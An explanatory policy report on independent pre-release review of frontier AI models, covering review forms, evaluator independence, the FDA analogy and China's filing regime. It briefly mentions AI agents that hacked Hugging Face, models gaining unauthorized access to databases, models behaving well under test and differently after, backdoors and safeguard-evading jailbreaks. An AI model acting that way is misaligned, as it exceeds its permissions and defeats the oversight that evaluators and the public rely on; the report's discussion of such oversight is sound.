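# Independent Review of New AI Systems Before Release, and Whether Markets Supply Safety

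## What a release review is and what a market might leave undone

In a release review, a body other than the company that developed a new AI system examines it before release. Governments have reviewed aircraft and medicines this way for decades. The idea is newer for AI, and at the end of 2026 lawmakers, developers and researchers still disagreed about whether such reviews are needed and how much force they should have.

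After a company trains an AI model, its staff test it and may find some things that worry them. In the United States, the company then decides, with few exceptions, whether outsiders may use the model. A release review would give another party a voice in that decision, or a veto. How much a review adds depends on the reviewer's skill and on what would happen without one. If customers and rivals already push developers to make their systems safe, a review mostly adds cost.

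A company releases a model when it lets people outside the company use it. It can offer the model through an app or an interface that other firms' software can call, or it can publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. A company can shut down an app but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Meta shared the weights of its LLaMa model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, according to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the developer's own company, often before any public release. It carries its own risks, since thieves can steal an unreleased model, and a developer may never release a model widely and instead sell only what the model helps it invent.

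Most proposals cover only frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include models up to one year behind the state of the art. Laws tend to use thresholds based on the computing power used in training instead. A 2023 US executive order set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act, then still in draft, set its at 10²⁵. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, concede that computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

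### Five forms of outside review

The table runs from the form with least force over a release to the form with most.

| Form | Who decides on release | Who pays | If the reviewer is late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notification | The developer | The developer pays for its own tests, the state for officials to read the results | The release goes ahead |
| Voluntary testing | The developer | A public tester's budget covers its staff; the developer bears the cost of giving access | The developer may wait or go ahead |
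| Mandatory testing without a veto | The developer, once it has met its duty | Taxes or a fee, as the law provides | A duty to submit the model holds nothing up; a duty to complete the test does |
| Audit of the developer | The developer, though customers, insurers or regulators may act on the auditor's opinion | Usually the developer | The last opinion goes stale, and the release goes ahead unless a law or contract demands a current one |
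| Approval | The reviewer | The developer pays for the evidence; fees or taxes pay the reviewer | The release waits, unless the law treats silence as consent |

The 2023 order required notification. Developers of models above the threshold had to tell the federal government about their training plans, their protections against theft and the results of their tests for dangerous capabilities. Anderljung and Korinek pointed out that if the Department of Commerce had learned that a dangerous model was about to be released without adequate safeguards, it was unclear what, if anything, the government could have done. California's Senate Bill 53 relies on similar disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes it as a way to gather evidence for later policy, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies may check their claims.

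In voluntary testing, the developer agrees to hand over the model. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that by May 2026 Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all had such agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body in the US Department of Commerce, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. A presidential order in June added an opt-in review of up to 30 days and ruled out mandatory licensing under the same framework, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. Such arrangements can be less voluntary than they sound. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks developers probably complied because resisting would have been worse for them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, goes further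 in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* and calls the result a "de facto licensing regime".

A law can also require developers to submit a model for testing but let them decide whether to release it. In May 2026 the White House was considering a similar review, which would not necessarily have kept any model from the public. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. That is right if the results go unused, but less clearly right if they reach someone who can act on them, such as a regulator with other powers or a hospital deciding what software to buy.

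An audit covers the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine internal deployment, information security and how a company makes safety decisions, because a test of one model can miss risks that arise elsewhere in the firm. They grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. The auditor has no veto. Its influence depends on others insisting on a clean opinion and on its own continued checking, because a change to the model can make an opinion misleading within days.

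Under an approval system, a company cannot release a model until the reviewer approves it. The Federal Aviation Administration treats new aircraft this way, and advocates most often propose the drug regulator as the example for AI. Approval also determines who bears the burden of proof. Anderljung and Korinek would require developers of the riskiest systems to give a regulator a "safety case", an argument that the system poses no unacceptable risk. They reject requiring the regulator to prove a model unsafe, because the risks are high and industry has far more technical expertise.

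The case for licensing goes back to a July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They gave three reasons to regulate frontier models: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a deployed model are hard to make reliable, and capabilities spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators and several means of enforcement. The strictest was to require a licence to deploy a model, and perhaps another to develop it. They did not ask for licences on the models of 2023, because they thought the burden might exceed the risk. They also warned that rules made too early could become hard to change and that regulation can strengthen incumbents.

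### What makes a reviewer independent

A reviewer's independence depends on who appoints and pays it, what it may see and whether it may publish. The American developers' own review programmes of late 2026 show how much each of these matters.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four research groups whose staff will examine its systems from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI chose all four. In many cases it also approves the individual team members, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That article is critical of OpenAI, and the magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI. Anthropic also chose its first evaluator, Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their auditors has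 repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

They start from the rule that an auditor's fee must not depend on the result, but explain that this rule is too weak because an auditor who hopes for another contract or continued access has a reason to be lenient. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies about 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. AI auditors may struggle to stay below such a threshold because there are so few frontier developers. Privileged access can also give evaluators a reason to be lenient, just as a fee can. In *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Indian Express, Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, says of evaluators' privileged access that "they know that it comes at a cost".

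The clearest gap between promise and practice is in what reviewers may see. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken in September of "employee-like access". The November terms offer a good deal, including model checkpoints (saved copies from partway through training), source code, training data and discussions with researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, and no assessor can read the company's internal messaging system, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

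Time also limits access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. When the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated a hack of the company Hugging Face by agents running on OpenAI's models, they planned two days on site but spent six, over three visits. They received the more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had flagged gaps.

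Publication has been the hardest point to settle. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic said that this did not describe all of its discussions, and that it requires approval of reports only when it has not worked with the evaluator before. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over full texts. The companies have reason to worry that an evaluator could carry trade secrets to a rival, but the information a company most wants to protect sometimes shows how risky a model is.

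*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, which are a compromise. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, but a reader could still end up with a conclusion and no evidence for it. Evaluators also face subtler pressure. METR and Redwood said they drafted and redacted their Hugging Face report partly with a risk in mind, that of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

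The state appoints and pays a government tester, so the developer does not control the tester's fees. Under a voluntary agreement, though, the developer still grants access to the system, and publication may depend on politics. Semafor reported that the Trump administration told companies in August 2026 that it would not publish even the framework for its reviews.

### The two errors of a gate

A gate is a release review whose outcome can stop or delay the release. Its two possible errors are false clearance, which means passing a dangerous system, and false block, which means stopping or delaying a safe one. A driving examiner can make the same errors, by passing someone who later causes a crash or failing someone who would have driven safely. Raising the pass mark prevents some crashes but fails more safe drivers. A longer, better test might reduce both errors, but it would also lengthen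 the queue, and each safe driver's extra wait is a small false block. False clearances are easier to notice, because crashes are reported in the news and nobody counts the safe drivers who failed.

Blocking a system is better than releasing it when blocking has the lower expected loss. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the system is dangerous. Let *H* be the harm if a dangerous system is released, and *B* the benefit the public loses if a safe one is blocked. Releasing has an expected loss of *pH* and blocking an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*, so blocking is better when *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*). If the harm would be 99 times the lost benefit, a risk above 1 percent justifies a block. If the two are equal, the risk has to exceed 50 percent. People who agree about a model's test results can therefore still disagree about its release, because they may estimate the harm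 or the lost benefit differently.

For a new technology, all three quantities are uncertain. Anderljung and Korinek recall that researchers had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, for nine months before anyone discovered that telling it to "think step by step" improved its reasoning. Even a careful reviewer can therefore clear a model whose abilities surface later. Wrongly blocking a technology can also do lasting damage, because a review that favours familiar designs can exclude safer ones. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, give the example of nuclear power. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and the industry settled on light water reactors, which in their account did not look like the best design for efficiency or safety even then.

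### When a market supplies safety without a rule

Bryan and Teodoridis ask regulators to name the precise market failure they mean to correct. There is no such failure when, for example, a software firm subscribes to a coding assistant that writes unreliable code. The firm bears the loss, since its own programs break and its own engineers repair them. It soon notices the problem and can switch to a rival's product, so the developer has to improve the assistant to keep the subscription. Bryan and Teodoridis suggest that this kind of competition may even produce more controllable AI without any developer aiming at safety. The firm does not need a release review here, provided that it can see the fault and has another product to switch to.

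Suppose a stranger uses a model to break into the computers of a hospital that bought nothing from the developer, and the hospital has to turn ambulances away. This is an external harm, one that falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers. The attacker is the customer and prefers weak safeguards. Honest customers gain little from strong safeguards and sometimes lose when the model refuses a legitimate security task. A developer that spends more on preventing such attacks may therefore sell no more than before. Markets do protect outsiders when something gives the developer a financial reason to prevent the harm, such as a tax, a court judgment or a large customer that is itself a likely victim. Conscience can also help, although competition has a mixed effect on it. Bryan and Teodoridis cite work by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole in which fiercer competition makes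 a safer but slightly worse product harder to sell, but also reduces the profit a firm gives up by acting morally.

Unequal information is a separate problem, and it can make a market fail even when buyers bear all the harm. A developer knows how it tested its model and what it found, and the buyer mostly does not. Brundage and colleagues point out that public documents rarely reveal the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. If buyers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, they will not pay extra for care, and the careful developer cannot recover what it spent. Economists call this the lemons problem, after the American slang for a bad used car. The problem fades when faults show up quickly in use, as with the coding assistant, but buyers may learn of a rare and severe fault too late. Warranties and trusted outside testers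 can close the information gap without required approval before release, which gives developers some commercial reason to pay for a credible audit. However, better information protects only the people who act on it, and the man who wants to attack the hospital may use the safety report to choose the model that did worst.

Safety can also be a public good, which means that one person's use leaves no less for others and that it is hard to keep anyone from using it. A published method for detecting deception in models is an example. The developer that does the research pays for it and its rivals benefit for free, so each has a reason to leave the work to someone else. A market still supplies some of this work when one firm gains enough from the result to cover the cost alone, or when it can keep the method secret and sell it. Several firms can also agree to split the cost. Bryan and Teodoridis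 expect some safety work to be easier to encourage outside the private sector, such as in universities.

None of these failures is by itself an argument for requiring a review before release, since taxes, public research money and liability might correct them at less cost. In September 2024, Bryan and Teodoridis read the economic literature as giving substantially more support to liability after the event than to restrictions beforehand while a technology's harms remain uncertain. They would keep prior restriction for harms that are "specific, foreseeable, and preventable". By November 2026, Ziosi could cite documented cases of models exploiting previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to outside databases. The attack on the hospital is now specific and foreseeable, but it is much less certain that a review before release could prevent it. Liability is also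 uncertain protection, because it deters only a developer that could pay for the damage.

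## Drug approval: the model most often proposed for AI

Since 1938, the United States has required companies to clear new medicines with a regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Andrew Tutt's 2017 law review article, *An FDA for Algorithms*, suggested doing the same for algorithms. In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which developers would release risky new models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The worry was that models like Anthropic's Mythos would help attackers break into business and government networks.

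The comparison soon lost its official backing. President Trump postponed signing an order on 21 May, and *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) treated this as the end of the idea. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that he signed another order on 2 June. That order requires no approval.

### How a drug gets approved

A company with a promising compound first tests its toxicity and dosing in the laboratory and on animals. Before testing it on people, the company files an investigational new drug application, which the FDA has up to 30 days to review. In the first phase of trials, a small group takes the drug so that researchers can find a tolerable dose. In the second, patients with the disease take it, and researchers look for signs that it works and for common side effects. In the third, researchers compare the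 drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. Salvador (2024), who proposes a similar approval process for AI in *Certified Safe*, writes that a single phase can last from a few months to four years.

The company then sends all its results to the FDA in a new drug application, and a team of reviewers has 6 to 10 months to decide. They weigh the drug's benefit against its risk for the patients who would take it, so a cancer drug may have side effects that nobody would accept in a headache pill. The company may advertise only the effects it has proved. After approval, the company and the agency keep watching for harm, because some side effects are too rare to show up in a trial. Companies usually recall a dangerous drug themselves, since continuing to sell it could ruin them.

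In 1937 a company could sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe. That year S.E. Massengill checked its Elixir Sulfanilamide for flavour, appearance and fragrance and shipped it around the country, mainly as a treatment for children with strep throat. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A company could still start selling if the FDA didn't object within a time limit. Salvador gives the limit as 60 days and Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, gives it as 180; the FDA could extend the 60 days to 180.

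The next change followed thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, mostly in Europe. Salvador credits an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, with rejecting it, but the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, points out that the agency was still reviewing the application when the harm came to light. American doctors had received some of the drug for experiments, and it caused 17 abnormal births in the United States. The 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments gave the FDA control over how companies test drugs on people and ended the automatic approval of drugs that the agency had not objected to within a time limit. They also required proof that a drug works.

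That last requirement had little to do with thalidomide. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on overpriced and insufficiently effective drugs since 1959, and the disaster gave him the votes. A reviewer working under the older law had kept thalidomide off the market, and two drug researchers quoted by the Cato Institute, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, argue that the 1962 rules would not have done so.

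### What the 1962 law cost

Peltzman tried to measure what patients lost by counting new chemical entities, meaning single-formula drugs that nobody had sold before. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To find out how much of the fall came from the law, he needed an estimate of what would have happened without it. He assumed that companies want a certain number of formulas on the market, *N\**, and that each year they close part of the gap between that number and the formulas already there. The number of new drugs in year *t* is then

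*n*ₜ = *k* (*N\**ₜ − *N*ₜ₋₁),

where *k* is the share of the gap that they close. He let *N\** depend on how many prescriptions pharmacies had recently filled and how much people had spent on doctors. When he fitted the equation to the years 1948 to 1962, *k* came out at about two-thirds. He then put in the later figures for prescriptions and spending, and the equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. He attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

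Peltzman had only fifteen years of data, and something else could have changed in the early 1960s, so he compared the United States with Britain. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971, a relative fall of 54 percent. His equation implies a fall of 66 percent for 1966 to 1971. He thought the 54 percent figure understated the loss, because British firms also sold in America and might drop a drug that could not cover the cost of approval there.

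Having fewer new drugs would benefit patients if the missing ones were useless. In *Peltzman Revisited*, a sympathetic review, Mulligan (2021) calls this perhaps the greatest challenge Peltzman faced. Peltzman reasoned that if the FDA was now screening out useless drugs, the ones that passed should hold their sales better than earlier drugs had, but they did not. Drugs that the American Medical Association rated ineffective were more common before 1963, but they took a slightly larger share of sales afterwards. Peltzman concluded that the law cost patients about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines.

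This method assumes that doctors and patients eventually notice when a drug does not work, which is partly what Kefauver doubted. The paper also leaves out the law's effect on safety, so it cannot show whether drug approval as a whole does more good than harm. It gives good reason to think the 1962 changes were expensive. By 1976, developing a drug cost an estimated $24 million, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, according to a later Cato Institute article.

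Some of that cost may have been avoidable. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in exchange for meeting targets on speed. According to Mulligan, a 2008 study by Tomas Philipson and colleagues found that the reforms benefited patients and drug developers with minimal loss of safety. But fees alone are not enough to speed up approval. After Congress introduced them for generic drugs in 2012, the median wait rose from 32 months to 42 by 2015. The law had long required a decision within 180 days, but nobody could enforce that deadline.

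### How strict the test should be

Like any approval gate, a drug trial can pass a drug that does not work or block one that does. By convention, a trial gives a useless drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* whether one standard makes sense for every disease.

*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015, an earlier version) describes the method in detail. Half the patients in a trial get the drug and half get a placebo or the existing treatment. The drug passes if its patients do better by more than a set margin. Montazerhodjat and Lo rate the harm of each error on a scale where 1 is death. The harm of taking a useless drug with side effects is 0.07 for every disease. The harm of missing out on a drug that works equals the severity of the disease,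 which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They then looked for the margin and trial size that would minimize expected harm to patients, assuming a new drug has an even chance of working.

| Disease | Severity | Patients in each half | Chance of clearing a useless drug | Chance of blocking a working drug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 1.2% |
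| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 1.3% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Conventional trial, for comparison | any | 1,345 | 2.5% | 10.0% |

The published version gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. The usual standard is therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer. People dying of pancreatic cancer have far more to lose if the FDA blocks a drug that works than if it approves one that doesn't.

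The tradeoff between the two errors is clearest when the trial size stays fixed. The conventional trial in the last row blocks 10 percent of working drugs. The paper's formulas imply that if the FDA lowered the bar to the pancreatic cancer level, the same trial would block only about 0.4 percent of working drugs but let through 28 percent of useless ones. Raising the bar to the prostate cancer level would let through only 1.2 percent of useless drugs but block about 16 percent of working ones.

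The rule from the previous section, to block when *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*), gives the same result. With a lost benefit *B* of 0.71 and a harm *H* of 0.07, the FDA should reject a pancreatic cancer drug only if it is more than 91 percent sure that the drug is useless. For prostate cancer, the threshold is about 42 percent. These thresholds depend on rough inputs, especially the single value for side effects, but a reviewer who refuses to choose inputs still makes the trade-off without stating it.

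The FDA has not adopted a separate threshold for each disease, but it has begun to accept a related approach, Bayesian statistics, which combines a trial's results with earlier evidence to estimate the chance that a treatment works. The agency issued guidance on such methods for medical devices in 2010 but issued none for drugs until its recent draft, according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026).

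### Salvador's plan for certifying AI

Salvador admires the FDA but takes most of the plan from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs. Developers would need a new agency's approval for any model they planned to train with more than 10²⁶ operations. The agency would evaluate the model itself, not the products that other firms build on it. The process has five phases, from the first idea to monitoring after release.

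The developer first reports how much computing power it plans to use, and for most projects the process ends there. The others need permission before training starts. To get it, the developer describes the model, shows that its data centres can resist theft, and predicts the model's capabilities at several points during training. If the model is much more capable than predicted, the agency can demand more security or pause the training. The developer therefore risks a delay if its predictions are too low, and pays for unnecessary security if they are too high.

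During training, the agency and the developer agree on requirements for release and a test for each one. The developer then runs the tests, and the agency checks the results. If the model passes, the agency issues a certificate specifying where and how the developer may deploy it. The agency keeps monitoring the model afterwards and can order a recall.

Salvador thinks much of this is feasible. Developers already work in similar phases, and few can afford to train such large models, so the agency would have few applications to review. Planning the tests during the months of training would also save time. This is harder with drugs, because researchers design each phase of trials around the results of the last.

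The list of requirements is harder. FAA rules are specific: emergency lights, for example, must work for at least 10 minutes after a landing, which an inspector can check with a stopwatch. Nobody knows how to write a complete list for a general AI model, or how to design a reliable test for each item. Developers could also secretly use an unapproved model internally. The computing threshold will also become outdated, because smaller models keep getting better. Mistral-7B, a model from late 2023 with 7 billion parameters, outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. Salvador therefore wants researchers to improve tests, and governments to start defining what counts as ready for release, before any approval regime begins.

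### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

The FDA approves a drug for particular uses. Doctors may prescribe it for others, but the reviewers know which patients and which benefit to weigh. The same AI model might help a student with homework, a nurse with paperwork and a criminal with a break-in. Isakov and colleagues suggest a more lenient standard for some diseases than for others, but a reviewer could not set different standards for different groups of AI users, because a single decision on the model's release has to cover all of them. Salvador's certificates would partly solve this by approving a model for a specific setting, such as use by trusted employees. A reviewer could also check only for a few specific dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, and not consider whether the model is useful. That would be closer to the safety test of 1938 than to the proof of effectiveness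 that Congress added in 1962.

A drug also stays the same after approval, while AI developers update their models and users discover ways to get more out of them. The original tests may therefore no longer describe the product in use. Reviewers could require a new test after each important change, but they would have to decide which changes are important. AI models can also be harder to recall. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the elixir, and they recovered 234 gallons. Inspectors could not retrieve a model's weights once people had downloaded them.

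Rare disasters are hard to detect in advance with both drugs and AI. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 74 percent chance of seeing no deaths. Monitoring after sale can catch the problem, and each bad reaction usually harms only the person who took the drug. AI testers can run far more trials, quickly and without putting patients at risk. But after a million test conversations without a failure, they can say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. That could still mean 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. If one of them could lead to an attack on a power grid, monitoring after release would catch the problem too late. For smaller and more frequent harms, such as fraud, monitoring should work much as it does for drugs.

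That calculation also assumes that real conversations resemble the test ones, but attackers will try to make theirs different. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic without planning to, whereas people who want to misuse a model read about how it works and plan around it. Salvador notes that researchers publish new ways to get past models' safeguards every month. A test result therefore shows only how well a model resisted the attacks that the testers knew about. Salvador also raises the possibility that a model will behave well during testing and differently afterwards, which a drug cannot do.

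### Would approval only slow things down?

In May 2026, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, responded to Hassett's proposal in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. He argues that a model is an information product, closer to a book than to a medicine. American law generally punishes harmful speech afterwards rather than making authors ask permission first. Published weights do resemble a publication in some ways. However, unlike a book, a model can break into a network, and the FDA already certifies some medical software.

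Castro also expects long delays. He points out that safety reviews for new aircraft take the FAA five to nine years, while developers often produce a new model within months. Frazier (2026) adds in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* that slow, uncertain drug reviews protect large companies from new competitors, and he fears that AI reviews would do the same. He concedes that more developers at the frontier may make the worst outcomes more likely.

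Peltzman's results seem to support them, but his baseline of about 40 new drugs a year comes from a period when companies already needed safety clearance. He measured the reduction in new drugs from adding proof of effectiveness, control over trials and reviews without a time limit. An AI review could leave out proof of effectiveness and set a time limit. The record before 1962 shows that an industry can produce many new products under a review with a narrow question and a deadline. The safety review may still have reduced the number of new drugs, since nobody knows how many would have appeared without it.

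Castro raises the harder objection that foreign developers will keep releasing powerful models, some with weights that anyone can download, so American firms would bear the cost of a review while attackers used other models. Medicine has a similar problem. Mulligan argues that when the FDA delays a treatment, some patients turn to potentially unsafe remedies outside its control, as happened before it approved the COVID-19 vaccines.

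The best reply is that even a temporary block can be useful. If an equally dangerous foreign model is six months away, a hospital has six months to repair its systems. Castro himself says the real problem is insecure software and the country should fix it, which takes time. The reply is much weaker if the foreign model is two weeks away, or if nobody uses the delay for repairs.

He also warns that a government could hold up a model for political reasons, and cites a recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. A law could limit the grounds for refusal and let developers appeal to a court, although the model might be outdated before the court ruled. Castro would instead give CAISI more money to test models in partnership with developers. That would help with the lack of good tests, which Salvador also considers urgent, but it would not stop a developer from releasing a model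 that CAISI had found dangerous.

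## China and the European Union: reviews already required by law

China already requires the kind of review before release that Castro opposes. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the safety of a chatbot or image generator and file it with the state before offering it to the Chinese public, and officials can delay its release until they are satisfied. They look mostly at its answers on politics and other sensitive subjects. The European Union requires developers to examine more serious dangers, but it lets those with the most capable models decide when to release them.

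### How a Chinese company files a service

The duty comes from the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which Chinese regulators issued in July 2023. It applies to services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people, and officials seem to think this covers nearly every product open to the public. On paper, the Measures only extend a registry that China created in 2022 for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in a feed. Companies could register those up to ten working days after launch. But for generative AI, the regulators added a second, much harder procedure, as Bit Wise explains in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the procedure between April and June 2024.

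The company first completes the older registration, which is largely a formality. It then sends documents to the cyberspace office of its province or city. *Shanghai Municipal Cyberspace Administration, Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing* (Mok, 2024) describes the notice that told Shanghai companies to file with the city's office. The documents include a report on the company's own safety tests, the questions it used, a list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data. The company also gives officials test accounts to try the service before launch. If the service's answers do not satisfy the officials, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. The provincial office passes the file to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, which publishes the number of each successful filing, according to the Guangzhou municipal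 government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*.

The lawyers disagreed about some of the steps. Some said provincial offices ran their own tests, others said the offices only forwarded documents, and a few said the CAC had hired outside agencies to do the testing. Practice may differ between provinces and may have changed since 2024.

A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register with the local office and show users the model's name and filing number.

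Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many firms merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators had turned registration into something close to a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The interviews support Sheehan when a company offers its own model to the public, because officials who can keep asking for changes can in practice block its release. Zhang's description better fits the lighter registration of apps.

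Tech Jack Solutions unofficially estimates that a filing takes three to six months and a registration takes two to three. One company in Hangzhou failed its first round for reasons it could not work out, and passed only after months of "guessing and adjusting", according to a Financial Times interview that NBC Chicago summarized. If officials do not explain why a company failed, it may spend those months fixing things that were never a problem.

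### The pass marks

Before officials review the service, the company must have it assessed against a published standard. The first version of that standard was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. The company may do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. If it does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment must sign the report.

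The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025 and kept the same marks.

| What the assessor checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, by hand | none | 4,000 items | at least 96% acceptable |
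| Training data, by software | none | 10% of the data | at least 98% acceptable |
| The service's answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | at least 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | refuses at least 95% |
| Questions it should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | refuses at most 5% |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. The last row prevents a service from passing by refusing anything that sounds political. The service must answer nearly all the questions in that bank, which must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The company must also update its questions every month.

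Companies may have to prepare far more questions than the standard requires. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the regulator wanted between 20,000 and 70,000.

The pass marks are less strict than they look, because the 90 percent is an average over all the questions, with no separate minimum for each risk. If 50 questions in a bank of 2,000 concern terrorism, a service could get them all wrong and lose only 2.5 percentage points. An average may be good enough for insults or copied text, but not for the rare disasters that drug trials can also miss.

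The 2025 standard also suggests using a bank of risk questions to improve the model and then testing it again. High scores may therefore partly reflect practice on similar questions, although officials can guard against this by asking different ones. Under TC260's rules, a company that misses a threshold can still report that it "partially" meets the requirements and explain how it plans to meet the rest. So officials have a good deal of discretion, and a company that meets every threshold may still fail.

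### What the Chinese tests cover

Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "socialist core values", which include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of personal rights such as privacy and reputation, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields like medicine. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 test questions, and each of the others needs at least 20, so the first two groups account for at least 850 of the minimum 2,000 questions.

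The 2024 document mentions the dangers that worry advocates of a Western release review. It tells companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test for these dangers. The requirements in the 2025 national standard leave the passage out. They tell companies to look for backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a model) and to watch for attacks on the service. These checks protect the service and its users, but they would not show whether the model could help a criminal break into a hospital's network.

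The Chinese word in the standard's title, *ānquán*, can mean either safety or security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly chose "safety" in its translation of the draft, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, because the text is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse. Officials could still test for dangerous abilities when they try a service, since one of the 31 risks is a catch-all for illegal content. But everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected them to concentrate on content.

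The rule also applies only to services offered to the public in China, so a company can use a powerful model internally, or launch it abroad first, without filing it. The rule does little to address Castro's worry about foreign models, because it was not written to protect hospitals in other countries.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets separate duties affecting release for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems are those intended for particular sensitive purposes, such as choosing among job applicants or guiding a medical device.

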